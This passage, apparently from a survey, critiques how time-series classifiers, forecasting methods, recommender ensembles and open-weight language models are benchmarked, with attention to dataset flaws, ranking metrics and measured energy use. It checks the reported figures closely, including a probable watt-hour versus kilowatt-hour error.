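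One of these datasets, CinCECGTorso, contains electrical heart signals of 1,639 values each. *TimePoint* (2025) lists 40 series for training and 1,380 for testing. The task is to identify which of four people a signal came from. Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026), in *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, traced all 128 datasets to their origins and found that these signals come from a 2007 contest with a different task, locating the damage from heart attacks.

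### How ROCKET and HIVE-COTE 2.0 work

ROCKET turns each series into a long row of numbers and gives the rows to a linear classifier. To get the numbers, it slides kernels, which are short lists of weights, along the series. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds up the products. For the series 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 0 and the kernel −1, 2, −1, the sums are −3, 6, −3 and 0. ROCKET keeps the largest sum (6) and the share of sums that are positive (1/4).

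ROCKET's kernels have 7, 9 or 11 random weights. In many kernels, the weights are spaced out so that they skip values in the series, which lets a short kernel detect a slow pattern. With 10,000 kernels, each series becomes 20,000 numbers. The method is fast because only the linear classifier at the end needs training.

*MINIROCKET* (Dempster, Schmidt and Webb, 2021) removed most of the randomness. It uses 84 fixed kernels, each with nine weights that are either −1 or 2, and keeps only the share of positive sums. Because every kernel uses the same two weights, the program can calculate the products once and reuse them. *MultiRocket* (Tan, Dempster and colleagues, 2021) also applies the kernels to the changes from one value to the next and keeps four numbers per kernel instead of one, which gives about 50,000 numbers per series.

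HIVE-COTE 2.0 combines four classifiers, each of which is itself a large ensemble. Middlehurst, Large and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE-COTE 2.0*, describe them:

- The shapelet classifier searches the training data for short stretches that are typical of one class. By default, it may search for an hour.
- The dictionary classifier converts pieces of each series into "words" and compares how often they occur. It tries 250 versions and keeps 50.
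- The interval classifier builds 500 decision trees from statistics on random sections of the series.
- Arsenal consists of 25 small copies of ROCKET.

Each of the four classifiers gives a probability for every class, and HIVE-COTE weights these by the fourth power of the classifier's estimated accuracy. A classifier with an estimate of 90% has 1.6 times the weight of one with 80%. Training the four separately on 112 datasets took 265 hours in total, while training the complete ensemble took 340. Most of the extra 75 hours presumably went into training the additional models that HIVE-COTE uses to estimate the accuracies.

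Some of this running time depends on settings. The shapelet classifier accounts for 116 of the hours, or about 62 minutes per dataset, mainly because of its one-hour search. The five slowest datasets took 150 hours in total, but HIVE-COTE reached 98% of its final accuracy on them when limited to four hours each.

### Two weeks or four minutes

These methods and the comparisons between them date from 2019 to 2023. On 109 datasets and a single CPU thread, HIVE-COTE 2.0 took more than two weeks to train and test, MultiRocket took about 40 minutes, and MiniRocket took just under four minutes. MultiRocket was at least 500 times as fast as HIVE-COTE 2.0, and MiniRocket at least 5,000 times. Tan and colleagues timed the two fast methods themselves but took HIVE-COTE 2.0's time from earlier publications, so differences in hardware and programming contribute to these ratios, though they can hardly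 explain a factor of 500.

Middlehurst and colleagues compared HIVE-COTE 2.0 with four other leading methods on 112 datasets. InceptionTime is a group of five neural networks, TS-CHIEF is a forest of decision trees, and HIVE-COTE 1.0 is the previous version. Accuracy gaps are in percentage points.

| Method | Training time | Mean gap to HIVE-COTE 2.0 | Median gap | HIVE-COTE 2.0 wins / loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
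| ROCKET | 2.9 h | 2.49 | 0.72 | 97 / 11 |
| InceptionTime | 87 h (on a GPU) | 1.69 | 0.37 | 74 / 32 |
| HIVE-COTE 2.0 | 340 h | – | – | – |
| HIVE-COTE 1.0 | 427 h | 1.06 | 0.69 | 82 / 25 |
| TS-CHIEF | 1,017 h | 1.36 | 0.41 | 77 / 29 |

HIVE-COTE 2.0 is faster and more accurate than both its predecessor and TS-CHIEF. Its lead over the other four methods is statistically significant, but the differences among those four are not. ROCKET therefore ranked about as well after three hours of training as TS-CHIEF did after six weeks.

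The significance tests are less clear for the faster methods. MiniRocket is faster than ROCKET and, on average, slightly more accurate, but it is significantly less accurate than both MultiRocket and HIVE-COTE 2.0. HIVE-COTE 2.0 beat MultiRocket on 59 of 109 datasets. Tan and colleagues mostly call this difference not significant, but they call it significant in one passage. The contradiction probably comes from the Holm correction, which sets a stricter threshold when many pairs of methods are tested. Ten methods make 45 pairs, so the strictest threshold falls from 0.05 to about 0.001. The difference between MultiRocket and HIVE-COTE 2.0 did not pass the corrected test.

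### What an average rank hides

Papers on the UCR archive usually summarise accuracy by average rank. They rank the methods on each dataset, with 1 for the most accurate, and average the ranks across datasets. Like TabArena's Elo ratings, average rank reflects which methods are more accurate on each dataset but not by how much.

On its worst dataset, ROCKET was 76 points less accurate than HIVE-COTE 2.0. That result accounts for more than a quarter of the mean gap between the two methods, but it affects an average rank no more than a narrow defeat would. The dataset is probably PigAirwayPressure, where ROCKET has a known weakness. MiniRocket corrected this by choosing thresholds differently, but MultiRocket was still 31 points behind HIVE-COTE there.

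Results on PigAirwayPressure are probably a poor reason to choose a method. The original researchers bled pigs to find out whether airway pressure could reveal internal bleeding. In the archive's version, the task is to identify which of 52 pigs produced the recording. Three datasets come from this study, and each counts as much in the average as any other.

Swelam and colleagues classify 52 of the 128 tasks as artificial, meaning that nobody would need the answer in practice. They also found 41 datasets whose test data are not independent of the training data. In PowerCons, 37% of the test series are exact copies of training series. For another 65 datasets, too little information survives to check whether the same person or recording session appears on both sides.

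### Pretrained models and energy measurements in 2026

HIVE-COTE 2.0 is still a standard baseline. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) compares a new pretrained model with it and with a combination of MultiRocket and its successor Hydra. *Big Models, Small Gains* (2026) reports that specialised methods have been at least as good as models pretrained on time series when researchers have compared the two.

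*RocketPFN* (O'Rourke, Trisovic and Bertsimas, 2026) replaced ROCKET's linear classifier with TabPFN-2.5, a pretrained model for tables. On 92 UCR datasets, this combination and HIVE-COTE 2.0 both had a mean accuracy of 90.0%, with the combination more accurate on 44 datasets and less accurate on 45. It took a median of 31 seconds per dataset split on a data-centre graphics card, whereas the published times for HIVE-COTE come from a single processor core. The comparison excludes datasets with more than ten classes, which TabPFN-2.5 can't handle.

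The kernels worked better than models pretrained on time series. TabPFN with only 100 kernels reached 87.4% accuracy on 103 datasets. When O'Rourke and colleagues replaced the kernels with one of three pretrained models, Mantis, MantisV2 or MOMENT, accuracy was between 84.5% and 85.9%. TabPFN also needs the series to be transformed in some such way first. It did no better than guessing on the raw values of ShapeletSim, a dataset in which one class contains a small triangular pulse at a random position. With 1,000 kernels, it was almost always right.

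In *TS2TabPFN*, Merlin and Silva (2026) used MultiRocket's numbers in the same way and ran their method and HIVE-COTE 2.0 on five datasets. They used CodeCarbon to measure the energy for training and testing on desktop computers with a gaming graphics card.

| Dataset | Time, HIVE-COTE 2.0 | Time, MultiRocket with TabPFN | Energy, HIVE-COTE 2.0 | Energy, MultiRocket with TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
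| BeetleFly | 157 s | 68 s | 1.54 Wh | 0.87 Wh |
| ACSF1 | 1,858 s | 90 s | 17.15 Wh | 1.09 Wh |
| CricketX | 2,955 s | 587 s | 28.33 Wh | 10.09 Wh |
| CinCECGTorso | 11,187 s | 114 s | 102.76 Wh | 1.66 Wh |
| LSST | 14,151 s | 1,225 s | 144.68 Wh | 34.90 Wh |

The new method used less energy on all five datasets, but it saved more time than energy because the graphics card raised its power draw. On LSST, it was 11.6 times as fast as HIVE-COTE, which used 4.1 times as much energy. HIVE-COTE's average power stayed between 33 and 37 W, so steady that CodeCarbon may have estimated it from the processor's rating. An error in that estimate could matter for BeetleFly, where the energy ratio is only 1.8, but not for CinCECGTorso, where it is 62.

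CinCECGTorso is an extreme case because it has few training series and many test series. HIVE-COTE spent 95% of its time there on testing, which is not counted in the 340 hours of training. The energy saving on this dataset may also have come with a loss of accuracy. In the experiments by O'Rourke and colleagues, HIVE-COTE reached 99.8% on CinCECGTorso and ROCKET with TabPFN only 88.5%, although their mean accuracies were identical.

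Counting wins and comparing mean accuracy can also give different rankings. Across 134 datasets, Merlin and Silva's method beat HIVE-COTE 2.0 on 69 and lost on 60, but HIVE-COTE 2.0 had the higher mean accuracy, 86.7% against 86.3%. Neither difference is large enough to show which method is better.

Merlin and Silva did not measure the energy MultiRocket uses with its usual linear classifier. Tan and colleagues timed that version at an average of 22 seconds per dataset on one thread, without a graphics card, so it may well use less energy than MultiRocket with TabPFN.

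The UCR datasets are small, which favours slow methods. *Pruning Extensions and Efficiency Trade-Offs for Sustainable Time Series Classification* (Fischer, Buschjäger and colleagues, 2026) tested ten methods, not including HIVE-COTE, on 20 larger datasets from the MONSTER collection, with between 9,000 and 200,000 series each. On a recent CPU, the most accurate methods, ConvTran (a neural network) and Hydrant (which combines Hydra with an interval method called Quant), also used the most energy per prediction. Hydra and Quant used much less on their own.

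On a graphics card, Hydra and the specialised neural networks used less than a tenth of the energy they had used on the CPU, Quant used about the same, and two simpler networks used up to four times as much. An older CPU generally used less energy than the recent one but took up to ten times as long. If any method took ten times as long and still used less energy, its average power on the older CPU must have been less than a tenth of that on the recent one. That is a large difference for two desktop processors, so errors in the CodeCarbon readings may have contributed.

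Fischer and colleagues also removed the 80% of features that mattered least to Hydra, Quant and Hydrant. This reduced the resources needed for predictions by 50–70%, and the methods kept 92–97% of their predictive quality.

### Ordinary classifiers on the same archive

Much of the archive may not need methods designed for time series. *Back to Basics* (Dhariyal, Le Nguyen and Ifrim, 2023) treated each series as a row in a table and ran a random forest and three linear classifiers from scikit-learn with default settings. On each of 109 datasets, it compared the best of these four with the best of ROCKET, MiniRocket and MultiRocket.

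| Result of the best ordinary classifier | Share of datasets |
|---|---|
| As accurate as the best ROCKET method, or more | 19.2% |
| Less accurate, but by under 10 points | 31.1% |
| Less accurate by 10 points or more | 49.5% |

The middle group is less impressive than it sounds, because the random forest was on average about five points behind MultiRocket there, seven times the median gap between ROCKET and HIVE-COTE 2.0. The comparison also relies on picking the best classifier after seeing the test results, whereas a user would have to choose one in advance. Over all 109 datasets, the random forest averaged 74%, compared with 86% for MiniRocket and MultiRocket.

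The ordinary classifiers were very fast. Training and testing on all 109 datasets took the random forest 53 seconds and ridge regression about five seconds, while MultiRocket took 73 minutes. MiniRocket took under four minutes, though on another machine. Saving three of those minutes would rarely justify giving up 12 points of accuracy.

The results depend strongly on the type of data. On eight datasets of light spectra, one of the linear methods averaged 90%, ahead of MiniRocket and MultiRocket at 86%. Spectra are ordered by wavelength, not time, and each column always refers to the same wavelength. On the three pig datasets, no ordinary classifier averaged more than 16%, while MiniRocket reached 94%.

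The order of the values in a series often makes little difference to accuracy. Swelam and colleagues cite an experiment that rearranged the values of every series in the same way, and accuracy barely changed on about a third of 112 datasets. A method that is good at finding patterns in time has little advantage on those datasets.

### A forecasting leaderboard with three winners

Averages cause similar problems in forecasting. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, tested 25 methods on the monthly spending of 1,887 business customers of their employer, Field Nation, an online marketplace for technicians. They divided the customers into four classes by how often each customer spends and how much the amounts vary.

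| Demand class | Spending pattern | Share of test cases | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Frequent, similar amounts | 35% | N-HiTS |
| Erratic | Frequent, varying amounts | 37% | DeepAR |
| Intermittent | Infrequent, similar amounts | 5% | IMAPA |
| Lumpy | Infrequent, varying amounts | 22% | DeepAR |

DeepAR, a neural network trained on all customers together, came first overall but led only two classes. IMAPA, a simple method designed for infrequent demand, led the intermittent class but came fifth overall. That class makes up only 5% of cases, so it hardly affects the overall ranking.

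Using DeepAR, the overall winner, for every customer with enough history would still have worked quite well. It achieved 52% of the possible improvement over the company's standard forecast, where 100% would mean always picking the best single method with hindsight. The company's own approach, which averages the three methods with the lowest past errors for each customer, achieved 55%.

Forecasting the marketplace's total instead of individual customers changed the ranking much more. The standard forecast takes the figure for the same month of the previous year and adjusts it for recent growth. It ranked second of 19 methods for the total but 17th for individual customers. The customers' ups and downs largely cancel out in the total, which makes it easy to predict. On M5, a public dataset of Walmart sales, a similar forecast ranked first of seven for total sales and last for single products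 in single stores.

More computing time did not guarantee a better rank either. Chronos T5-Large took roughly fifty times as long per series as any of the other five pretrained forecasting models in the test, but it ranked 20th of 25 on individual customers, behind all five.

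## MovieLens and other recommendation datasets: what ensembles cost

The ensembles in HIVE-COTE and TabArena gain accuracy but require training and running several models. Nitschke, Wegmeth and Beel (2026), in *Ensembles at Any Cost?*, measured how much energy ensembles use in recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products based on people's past choices. The same group had earlier found that well-chosen ensembles improved recommendations by 8.6% on average over the best single model, but hadn't measured energy. The paper is based on Nitschke's bachelor's thesis, *The Environmental Impact of Ensemble Techniques in Recommender Systems* (2025), which lists the results for every model.

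### Predicting ratings and ranking items

The experiments cover two tasks. In rating prediction, a model guesses how many stars a user gave an item. The usual measure is the root mean squared error:

RMSE = √(average of (predicted rating − actual rating)²)

A lower RMSE is better, and large errors count for more. Four predictions that are each off by half a star have an RMSE of 0.5. Three perfect predictions and one that is off by two stars have the same average error but an RMSE of 1.

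In ranked recommendation, a model lists ten items for each user, and NDCG@10 measures how near the top it puts the ones the user liked. Each liked item on the list earns 1 / log₂(position + 1) points, which is 1 for first place, 0.631 for second and 0.289 for tenth. Dividing the total by the highest possible total gives a score from 0 to 1. If a user liked two of the test items and the model lists them second and fifth, the score is (0.631 + 0.387) / (1 + 0.631) = 0.624.

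Combining models helps when they make different mistakes. If a user gave a film four stars and two models predict 3.4 and 4.4, the average of 3.9 is closer than either. If both predictions are too low, the average is less accurate than the better one.

### 93 runs on four datasets

MovieLens-100K has 100,000 film ratings and MovieLens-1M has one million. ModCloth has 82,790 ratings of clothes, fewer than two per customer, and Anime has 7.8 million ratings of Japanese animation. Nitschke and colleagues tried 13 rating models and 12 ranking models on each of the four datasets, and 93 of the 100 runs succeeded. They measured the whole desktop computer's energy use with a smart plug and logged its readings with *EMERS* (Wegmeth, Vente and colleagues, 2024).

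Each task had four ensembles. "Average" takes the mean of the members' predictions, "Weighted" gives some members more influence, and "Top Performers" averages only a few of the best models. For ratings, the fourth is "Stacking", which trains a small model to combine the predictions, and for rankings it is "Rank Fusion", which combines items' positions in the members' lists.

The table compares the most accurate ensemble with the best single model. The percentages come from the published scores and energy figures.

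| Dataset | Task | Best single model | Most accurate ensemble | Accuracy gain | Extra energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | Rating | SVD++ | Top Performers | 0.42% | 53% |
| MovieLens-1M | Rating | SVD++ | Top Performers | 0.96% | 19% |
| ModCloth | Rating | SVD++ | Average | 0.88% | 3,550% |
| Anime | Rating | SVD | Top Performers | 1.2% | 2,000% |
| MovieLens-100K | Ranking | User-KNN | Average | 5.7% | 103% |
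| MovieLens-1M | Ranking | User-KNN | Rank Fusion | 5.7% | 270% |
| ModCloth | Ranking | Item-KNN | Weighted | 1.7% | 76% |
| Anime | Ranking | User-KNN | All four ran out of memory | – | – |

SVD represents each user and each item as a short list of learned numbers and predicts a rating from the two lists. SVD++ also uses which items a user chose to rate. User-KNN recommends items that similar users liked, and Item-KNN recommends items similar to those the user liked.

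Gains in RMSE and in NDCG@10 aren't comparable. On MovieLens-1M, predicting the average rating for every film gives an RMSE of 1.114, and SVD++ lowers it to 0.8625. The ensemble's 0.96% reduction in RMSE is about 3% as large as that improvement.

Nitschke and colleagues report accuracy gains of 0.3% to 5.7%, but this range leaves out ensembles that did worse than a single model. On MovieLens-1M, averaging four models was slightly less accurate than SVD++ alone and used 80% more energy. On Anime, Stacking had an RMSE 8% higher than SVD's and used 23 times the energy.

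SVD is much more attractive when energy is counted. On MovieLens-1M, it ranked only sixth in accuracy among the 13 rating models, behind SVD++ and all four ensembles. Its RMSE was 2.1% higher than that of the most accurate model, the ensemble Top Performers, but it used 3% as much energy. SVD and Top Performers are both on the Pareto front, along with SVD++ and two very simple models. Top Performers dominates the other three ensembles.

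### Why the overhead ranges from 19% to thousands of per cent

An ensemble's overhead is the extra energy it uses compared with the best single model:

overhead = (energy of all members + energy of combining them) / energy of the best single model − 1

An ensemble can use several times as much energy as its best single model if that model uses little, but only slightly more if that model is the member that uses the most. The Top Performers ensemble combines SVD and SVD++, and the table gives energy use as a multiple of SVD's.

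| Dataset | SVD | SVD++ | Top Performers | Best single model | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 1 | 28 | 33 | SVD++ | 19% |
| Anime | 1 | 18 | 21 | SVD | 2,000% |

The ensemble's resource use relative to its members is similar on both datasets. The overhead differs because it is measured against the more accurate member, which is SVD++ on MovieLens-1M and SVD on Anime. The overhead would be 15% on Anime if measured against SVD++, and about 3,200% on MovieLens-1M if measured against SVD.

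On MovieLens-1M, the ensemble uses 19% more energy than SVD++ alone and 33 times as much as SVD alone. The gain in accuracy is small because the two models make very similar errors. If the ensemble is a plain average, the three RMSE values imply a correlation of 0.94 between the two models' errors.

A large percentage overhead can also be a small amount of electricity. The ModCloth ensemble with an overhead of 3,550% used less additional energy than the MovieLens-1M ensemble with an overhead of 19%.

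The paper gives 2,549% as the largest overhead, although its own ModCloth figures imply 3,550%. The tables in the thesis show that the lower number compares the Weighted ensemble's average energy over all four datasets with SVD's average, and Anime dominates both averages. The thesis also gives a maximum of 3,545% for a single dataset.

On ModCloth, SVD++ is a doubtful reference. A simple model that considers only how generously each customer rates and how popular each item is had a lower RMSE than SVD++ (0.9420 against 0.9440) and used about half the energy. Nitschke and colleagues left the simple model out because they compared ensembles only with "optimized" models.

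### A probable error in the units

The reported energy use of SVD on Anime is 0.0099 Wh, or 36 J. The computer drew 71.2 W when idle, so it would use that much in half a second even without training anything. Training a model on millions of ratings takes far longer than that, so the unit must be wrong.

The figures make sense if they are in kilowatt-hours. The developers of Surprise, the software library behind the rating models, publish running times for training and testing a model five times on a laptop. The table compares these with the longest time each run could have taken, assuming the computer drew only its idle power. It draws more when working, so the true times would be shorter.

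| Model and dataset | Longest time, figures in Wh | Longest time, figures in kWh | Surprise's published time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVD, MovieLens-100K | 0.005 s | 5 s | 6 s |
| SVD++, MovieLens-100K | 0.09 s | 92 s | 82–99 s |
| SVD, MovieLens-1M | 0.07 s | 71 s | 67 s |
| SVD++, MovieLens-1M | 2 s | 33 min | 35–41 min |

The computers differ, so the close match is partly luck, but a factor of 1,000 is hard to explain otherwise. In *Green Recommender Systems*, Wegmeth, Vente and colleagues (2025) read energy in kilowatt-hours from the same type of plug. On MovieLens-1M, every model they tested used at least 0.8 Wh, while the highest figure in the thesis is 0.07 Wh.

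With the corrected unit, the Anime ensemble used about 208 Wh and SVD about 10 Wh. Their emissions would be 54 g and 2.6 g of CO₂, not 54 mg and 2.6 mg. The overheads stay the same because they are ratios.

Small datasets also use too little energy for the plug to measure precisely, since according to the thesis it measures in steps of 0.1 Wh. On MovieLens-100K, the corrected figures are 0.087 Wh for User-KNN and 0.177 Wh for the Average ensemble. The 103% overhead is therefore based on a difference of less than one step. Repeating each run a hundred times and dividing the total by a hundred would have given a far more reliable figure.

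### Ensembles that used less energy than their members

A more serious problem with the 103% overhead is that it doesn't fit the four members the thesis lists for that ensemble: User-KNN, Item-KNN, ALS and BPR. BPR, which learns from pairs of items, used 6.6 times as much energy on its own as the whole ensemble, so either the ensemble didn't include BPR or it reused an already-trained model. Training and running all four members separately would take about 1,500% more energy than User-KNN alone.

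Each rating ensemble that averages four models used somewhat more energy than its members combined, as expected. But on ModCloth, the stacking ensemble used less than half the energy of one of its listed members. Nitschke suggests that stacking can save energy by giving less weight to models that use a lot of it, but this can't explain the saving, because a model with a low weight still has to be trained and run.

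These doubts also apply to the advice to combine only a few strong models. Nitschke and colleagues call Top Performers consistently the most energy-efficient ensemble, but in the ranking task on MovieLens-1M, Average used less energy and was more accurate. In the rating task, Top Performers used less energy than Average on all four datasets and was more accurate on three.

### Running out of memory

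On Anime, the ranking ensembles failed while combining their members' scores. With 73,515 users and 11,200 items, a full table has 823 million scores, or 6.6 GB at eight bytes each. Four such tables would nearly fill the computer's 32 GB of memory. If the ensembles failed because they ran out of memory, processing the users in smaller groups would have solved the problem.

One of the rating models also failed on Anime, which the thesis attributes to a table of similarities between items that needed 34.5 GB. But a table for 11,200 items would take only about 1 GB, while one for all the users would take 43 GB, so the program was probably comparing users. A table of items might have fitted into memory. Both failures are problems for anyone using the software as it is, but they don't show that ensembles are impossible on a dataset of this size.

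### Carbon accounting in recommender research

According to Wegmeth and colleagues, a 2023 paper by Giuseppe Spillo and co-authors was the first to study the trade-off between accuracy and carbon emissions in recommender systems. In *From Clicks to Carbon* (2024), Vente, Wegmeth and colleagues estimated the emissions of whole research papers, putting a typical paper that uses deep learning (large neural networks) at 3,297 kg of CO₂. The expanded version, *Green Recommender Systems*, gives 2,909 kg, which is more than one passenger's share of a flight from New York to Melbourne.

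The later estimate starts from an average of 0.45 kWh to train and test one model on one dataset:

7 models × 3 datasets × 16 settings × 0.45 kWh = 151.2 kWh

151.2 kWh × 40 × 0.481 kg of CO₂ per kWh = 2,909 kg

The factor of 40 accounts for trial runs, failed runs and debugging. It is the median answer from developers and practitioners the researchers interviewed, whose answers ranged from 5 to 300. The estimate is very rough, since those two extremes would put a paper's emissions at 364 kg and almost 22 tonnes. Without the factor, the estimate would be 73 kg. *Reproducibility Study of "XRec"* (2025), which tested a recommender built on a large language model, reports 36 kg for all its experiments, assuming the graphics card always drew its full 400 W.

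Wegmeth and colleagues also report that experiments in deep-learning papers emit 42 times as much carbon dioxide equivalent as those in papers that use traditional models, but this figure compares 2023 models, datasets and hardware with those of 2013. When both kinds of model ran on the same twelve datasets, deep learning used about eight times as much energy (0.68 kWh against 0.09 kWh per run), and its average NDCG@10 was no higher. The neural network MacridVAE used almost 60 times as much energy as User-KNN and was about as accurate. All the models ran with default settings, so tuning could change their accuracy.

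The energy ranking can reverse once the models are in use. MacridVAE used 1.75 kWh to train and 0.04 kWh for each round of recommendations to every user. One version of SVD used 0.0004 kWh to train but 0.28 kWh for each round. From the eighth round on, SVD has used more energy in total.

Among deep-learning models, those that use more energy may still give better recommendations. *A Reproducible Analysis of Sequential Recommender Systems* (2024) compared five models that predict a user's next choice from the order of earlier ones, and the models with higher emissions tended to have a higher NDCG@10. Wegmeth and colleagues left out transformers, the type of network behind large language models, although 55% of the full papers at the field's main conference in 2024 used them.

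The number of interactions in a dataset is a poor guide to how much energy a model will use on it. MovieLens-1M has half as many interactions as Gowalla, a dataset of visits to places, but the average model used only 9% as much energy on it. Gowalla has about ten times as many users and 48 times as many items, so models have far more possible user-item pairs to score. A model that uses little energy on MovieLens may therefore use a lot for a shop with a large catalogue.

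Hardware made a similar difference. A MacBook Pro with Apple's M1 chip used a tenth of the energy of a workstation with a large graphics card but took three times as long. The laptop's energy figure needs checking, because a measurement at the wall plug misses energy that comes from the battery. Wegmeth and colleagues give the laptop's idle power as 1 W, but in 2024 they had measured 12 W on a laptop with the same specifications.

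## Question-answering benchmarks: measured energy of open-weight language models

The energy needed to answer a question depends on both the question and the language model, partly because two models can write very different amounts of text in reply to the same question. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) measured this energy on seven benchmarks for 86 checkpoints. A checkpoint is a published set of weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and "open-weight" means anyone can download them.

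The checkpoints date from July 2024 to August 2026 and have between 0.8 billion and 400 billion parameters. Some are copies of others in a more compact number format. Many can answer with or without "thinking", which means writing out their reasoning first. Counting each thinking mode separately gives 136 configurations, 134 of them with complete results. All of them got the same questions:

| Benchmark | Task | Questions |
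|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 541 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 1,000 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 198 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics | 500 |
| AIME 2025 and 2026 | Competition mathematics | 60 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 175 |
| BFCL v3 | Using software tools | 2,073 |

Yang and Armour kept the machines fully loaded by starting new questions as soon as earlier ones finished. They took power readings from the hardware's own sensors and discarded those from the beginning and end of each run, when the load was lower. The main figures cover the graphics processors but not the rest of the computer or the cooling.

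### Fronts for three sizes of machine

Large models need bigger machines, and the same model uses different amounts of energy on different machines. Yang and Armour therefore grouped the checkpoints by how much memory they need and drew a Pareto front for each group rather than for each benchmark.

| Memory | Machine | Checkpoints | Non-thinking model within five points of the top score |
|---|---|---|---|
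| 32 GB | RTX 5090, a gaming card | 31 | Qwen3.5-9B |
| 96 GB | RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card | 29 | Gemma-4-31B |
| 512 GB | Server with eight H100 cards | 26 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B |

The score is the average over the seven benchmarks. The energy figure is the geometric mean of the energy used in one pass through each benchmark, so doubling the energy on a short test like IFEval changes the mean as much as doubling it on LiveCodeBench, which uses several times as much energy.

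The main comparison uses one number format per group, which leaves 82 configurations, and only 21 of them are on a front. The other 61 used a median of 2.6 to 4.8 times as much energy, depending on the group, as the most frugal configuration that scored at least as well. The largest gap was 27-fold. Granite-4.2-30B with thinking scored 77.6 and used 1,307 Wh, while Gemma-4-26B-A4B without thinking scored 79.5 and used 49 Wh. ("A4B" means that only 4 billion of the model's 26 billion parameters are active for any one token.)

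Three separate fronts can include more configurations than one. A single front for all 82 configurations could have at most 21 members, because any configuration on it would also be on its own group's front.

A thinking configuration had the highest score in every group, but the non-thinking models in the table scored within five points of it using a sixth to a quarter of the energy. Six of the 42 thinking configurations are on a front, compared with 15 of the 40 others.

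The fronts are fairly stable. Yang and Armour redrew them 2,000 times with random variation in scores and energy, and 18 of the 21 members each stayed in at least 85% of the draws. The least stable member, GLM-4.5-Air without thinking, stayed in 49%. When they left out any one benchmark, 16 of the 21 members remained, so about a quarter of the places depend on which benchmarks are used.

Energy per correct answer varies widely between benchmarks and between models of similar accuracy. The median was 0.12 Wh on IFEval and 5.9 Wh on LiveCodeBench. On AIME, 29 configurations got at least 80% of the answers right, using from 1.5 Wh per correct answer (gpt-oss-120b at medium reasoning effort) to 50 Wh (GLM-4.7 with thinking). These two ran on different machines, which may explain part of the 33-fold gap.

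Newer models scored higher, but Yang and Armour found no clear trend in energy per point of score. The estimates are imprecise, partly because the study includes few models from before mid-2025.

### Token count as a stand-in for energy

Counting tokens is much easier than measuring energy, since the software that runs a model already keeps count. The two are related by

energy per answer = tokens written × energy per token.

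Ranking models by tokens is therefore a reliable way to rank them by energy only if energy per token is about the same for every model. In the study by Yang and Armour, the 90th percentile of energy per token was three to ten times the 10th, and energy per token was almost unrelated to the number of tokens a model generated. Ranking by tokens put 18–24% of model pairs in the wrong order (a Kendall's tau of 0.52 to 0.64). Ranking by the number of active parameters was even less accurate.

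Token counts separate thinking from non-thinking configurations well, which accounts for much of their overall correlation with energy. Within either group, they predict energy less well. On the RTX 5090, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-4-E2B wrote nearly the same number of tokens, but Gemma-3-12B used 23 times as much energy. Its weights take up about three quarters of the card's memory, which probably kept the card from processing many questions at once.

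Replacing energy with tokens also changes the fronts. With all number formats included, only 10 of the 25 members of the three energy fronts are also on the token fronts. Gemma-4-26B-A4B drops out because it generates many tokens that use little energy each. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct joins, as it generates few tokens at about 3 J each.

Hugging Face's earlier test, *The GPT-OSS models are here… and they're energy-efficient!* (August 2025), compared seven models that all wrote the same number of tokens. At 100 tokens, energy per answer ranged from 2.0 Wh for GPT-OSS-20B to 19.0 Wh for Command-A. The order also depended on the length. At 25 tokens, GPT-OSS-120B used less than half as much energy as Phi-4 (1.84 Wh against 4.03 Wh), but at 100 tokens it used slightly more (8.31 Wh against 7.93 Wh). A fixed-length test is a poor guide to energy use on real questions, though, because it doesn't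 measure how much each model would have written without the limit.

Absolute energy figures are even harder to apply to other setups. In Hugging Face's test, Llama-3.1-70B used about 350 J per token on eight A100 cards. Although Yang and Armour also gave their model only one question at a time, they measured 33 J per token for a Llama-based model of the same size on eight newer H100 cards.

### Other hardware and lighter loads

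Yang and Armour ran the 96 GB group on three more machines: the GH200 server chip, the GB10 desktop chip and a pair of older A6000 cards. The energy ranking hardly changed, with a Spearman's rho of 0.99 between each machine and the RTX PRO 6000, which means a typical shift of about two places in a list of 47. The front changed by at most one model.

Energy use changed much more, from about half of the RTX PRO 6000's on the GB10 to about twice as much on the A6000 pair. However, the GB10's reading leaves out memory, which the readings for ordinary graphics cards include. When Yang and Armour counted the whole chip package, the GB10's median energy relative to the RTX PRO 6000 rose from 0.61 to 1.03. The package also includes a CPU, which accounts for about 10% of its energy, so a fair figure without the CPU is probably a little over 0.9.

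All of these machines have NVIDIA chips and ran the same software version. Among the ImageNet classifiers, changing the software reordered the models more than changing the card did, but nobody has tested whether this is also true of the language models.

Across 28 pairs, models with weights stored in an 8-bit format called FP8 used 27% less energy than the 16-bit originals, and the median score fell by only 0.15 points. But in the bias tests by El Kady and colleagues, the 8-bit version of a model used far more energy than the 16-bit one. The saving probably depends on whether the chip and the software can calculate efficiently in the smaller format.

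Server load affects energy use more than the number format does. Yang and Armour reran seven configurations on the H100 server with one question at a time. The server produced tokens at an eleventh of the speed but drew two thirds of the power, so energy per token rose 6.6-fold on average. The increase ranged from 2.9-fold to 18.5-fold, so the energy ranking could differ between a lightly used server and a busy one.

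Commercial services are usually busy. A Microsoft study, *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2026), estimates a median of 0.31 Wh per query for large, well-run systems. It concludes that prominent estimates and measurements made under other conditions are 4 to 20 times too high.

### Medical questions: four models that accuracy can't separate

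Sudhi and colleagues' study of medical questions is much smaller. It covers 13 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Each was tested in its original form and again after fine-tuning (further training) on medical questions, for a total of 26 configurations. All ran on one A40 graphics card, and the energy figures come from CodeCarbon.

Four of the original models have nearly the same accuracy:

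| Model | Published accuracy | Energy | Accuracy with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 0.038 kWh | 66.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.1% | 0.060 kWh | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 68.6% | 0.040 kWh | 66.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.1% | 0.066 kWh | 67.8% |

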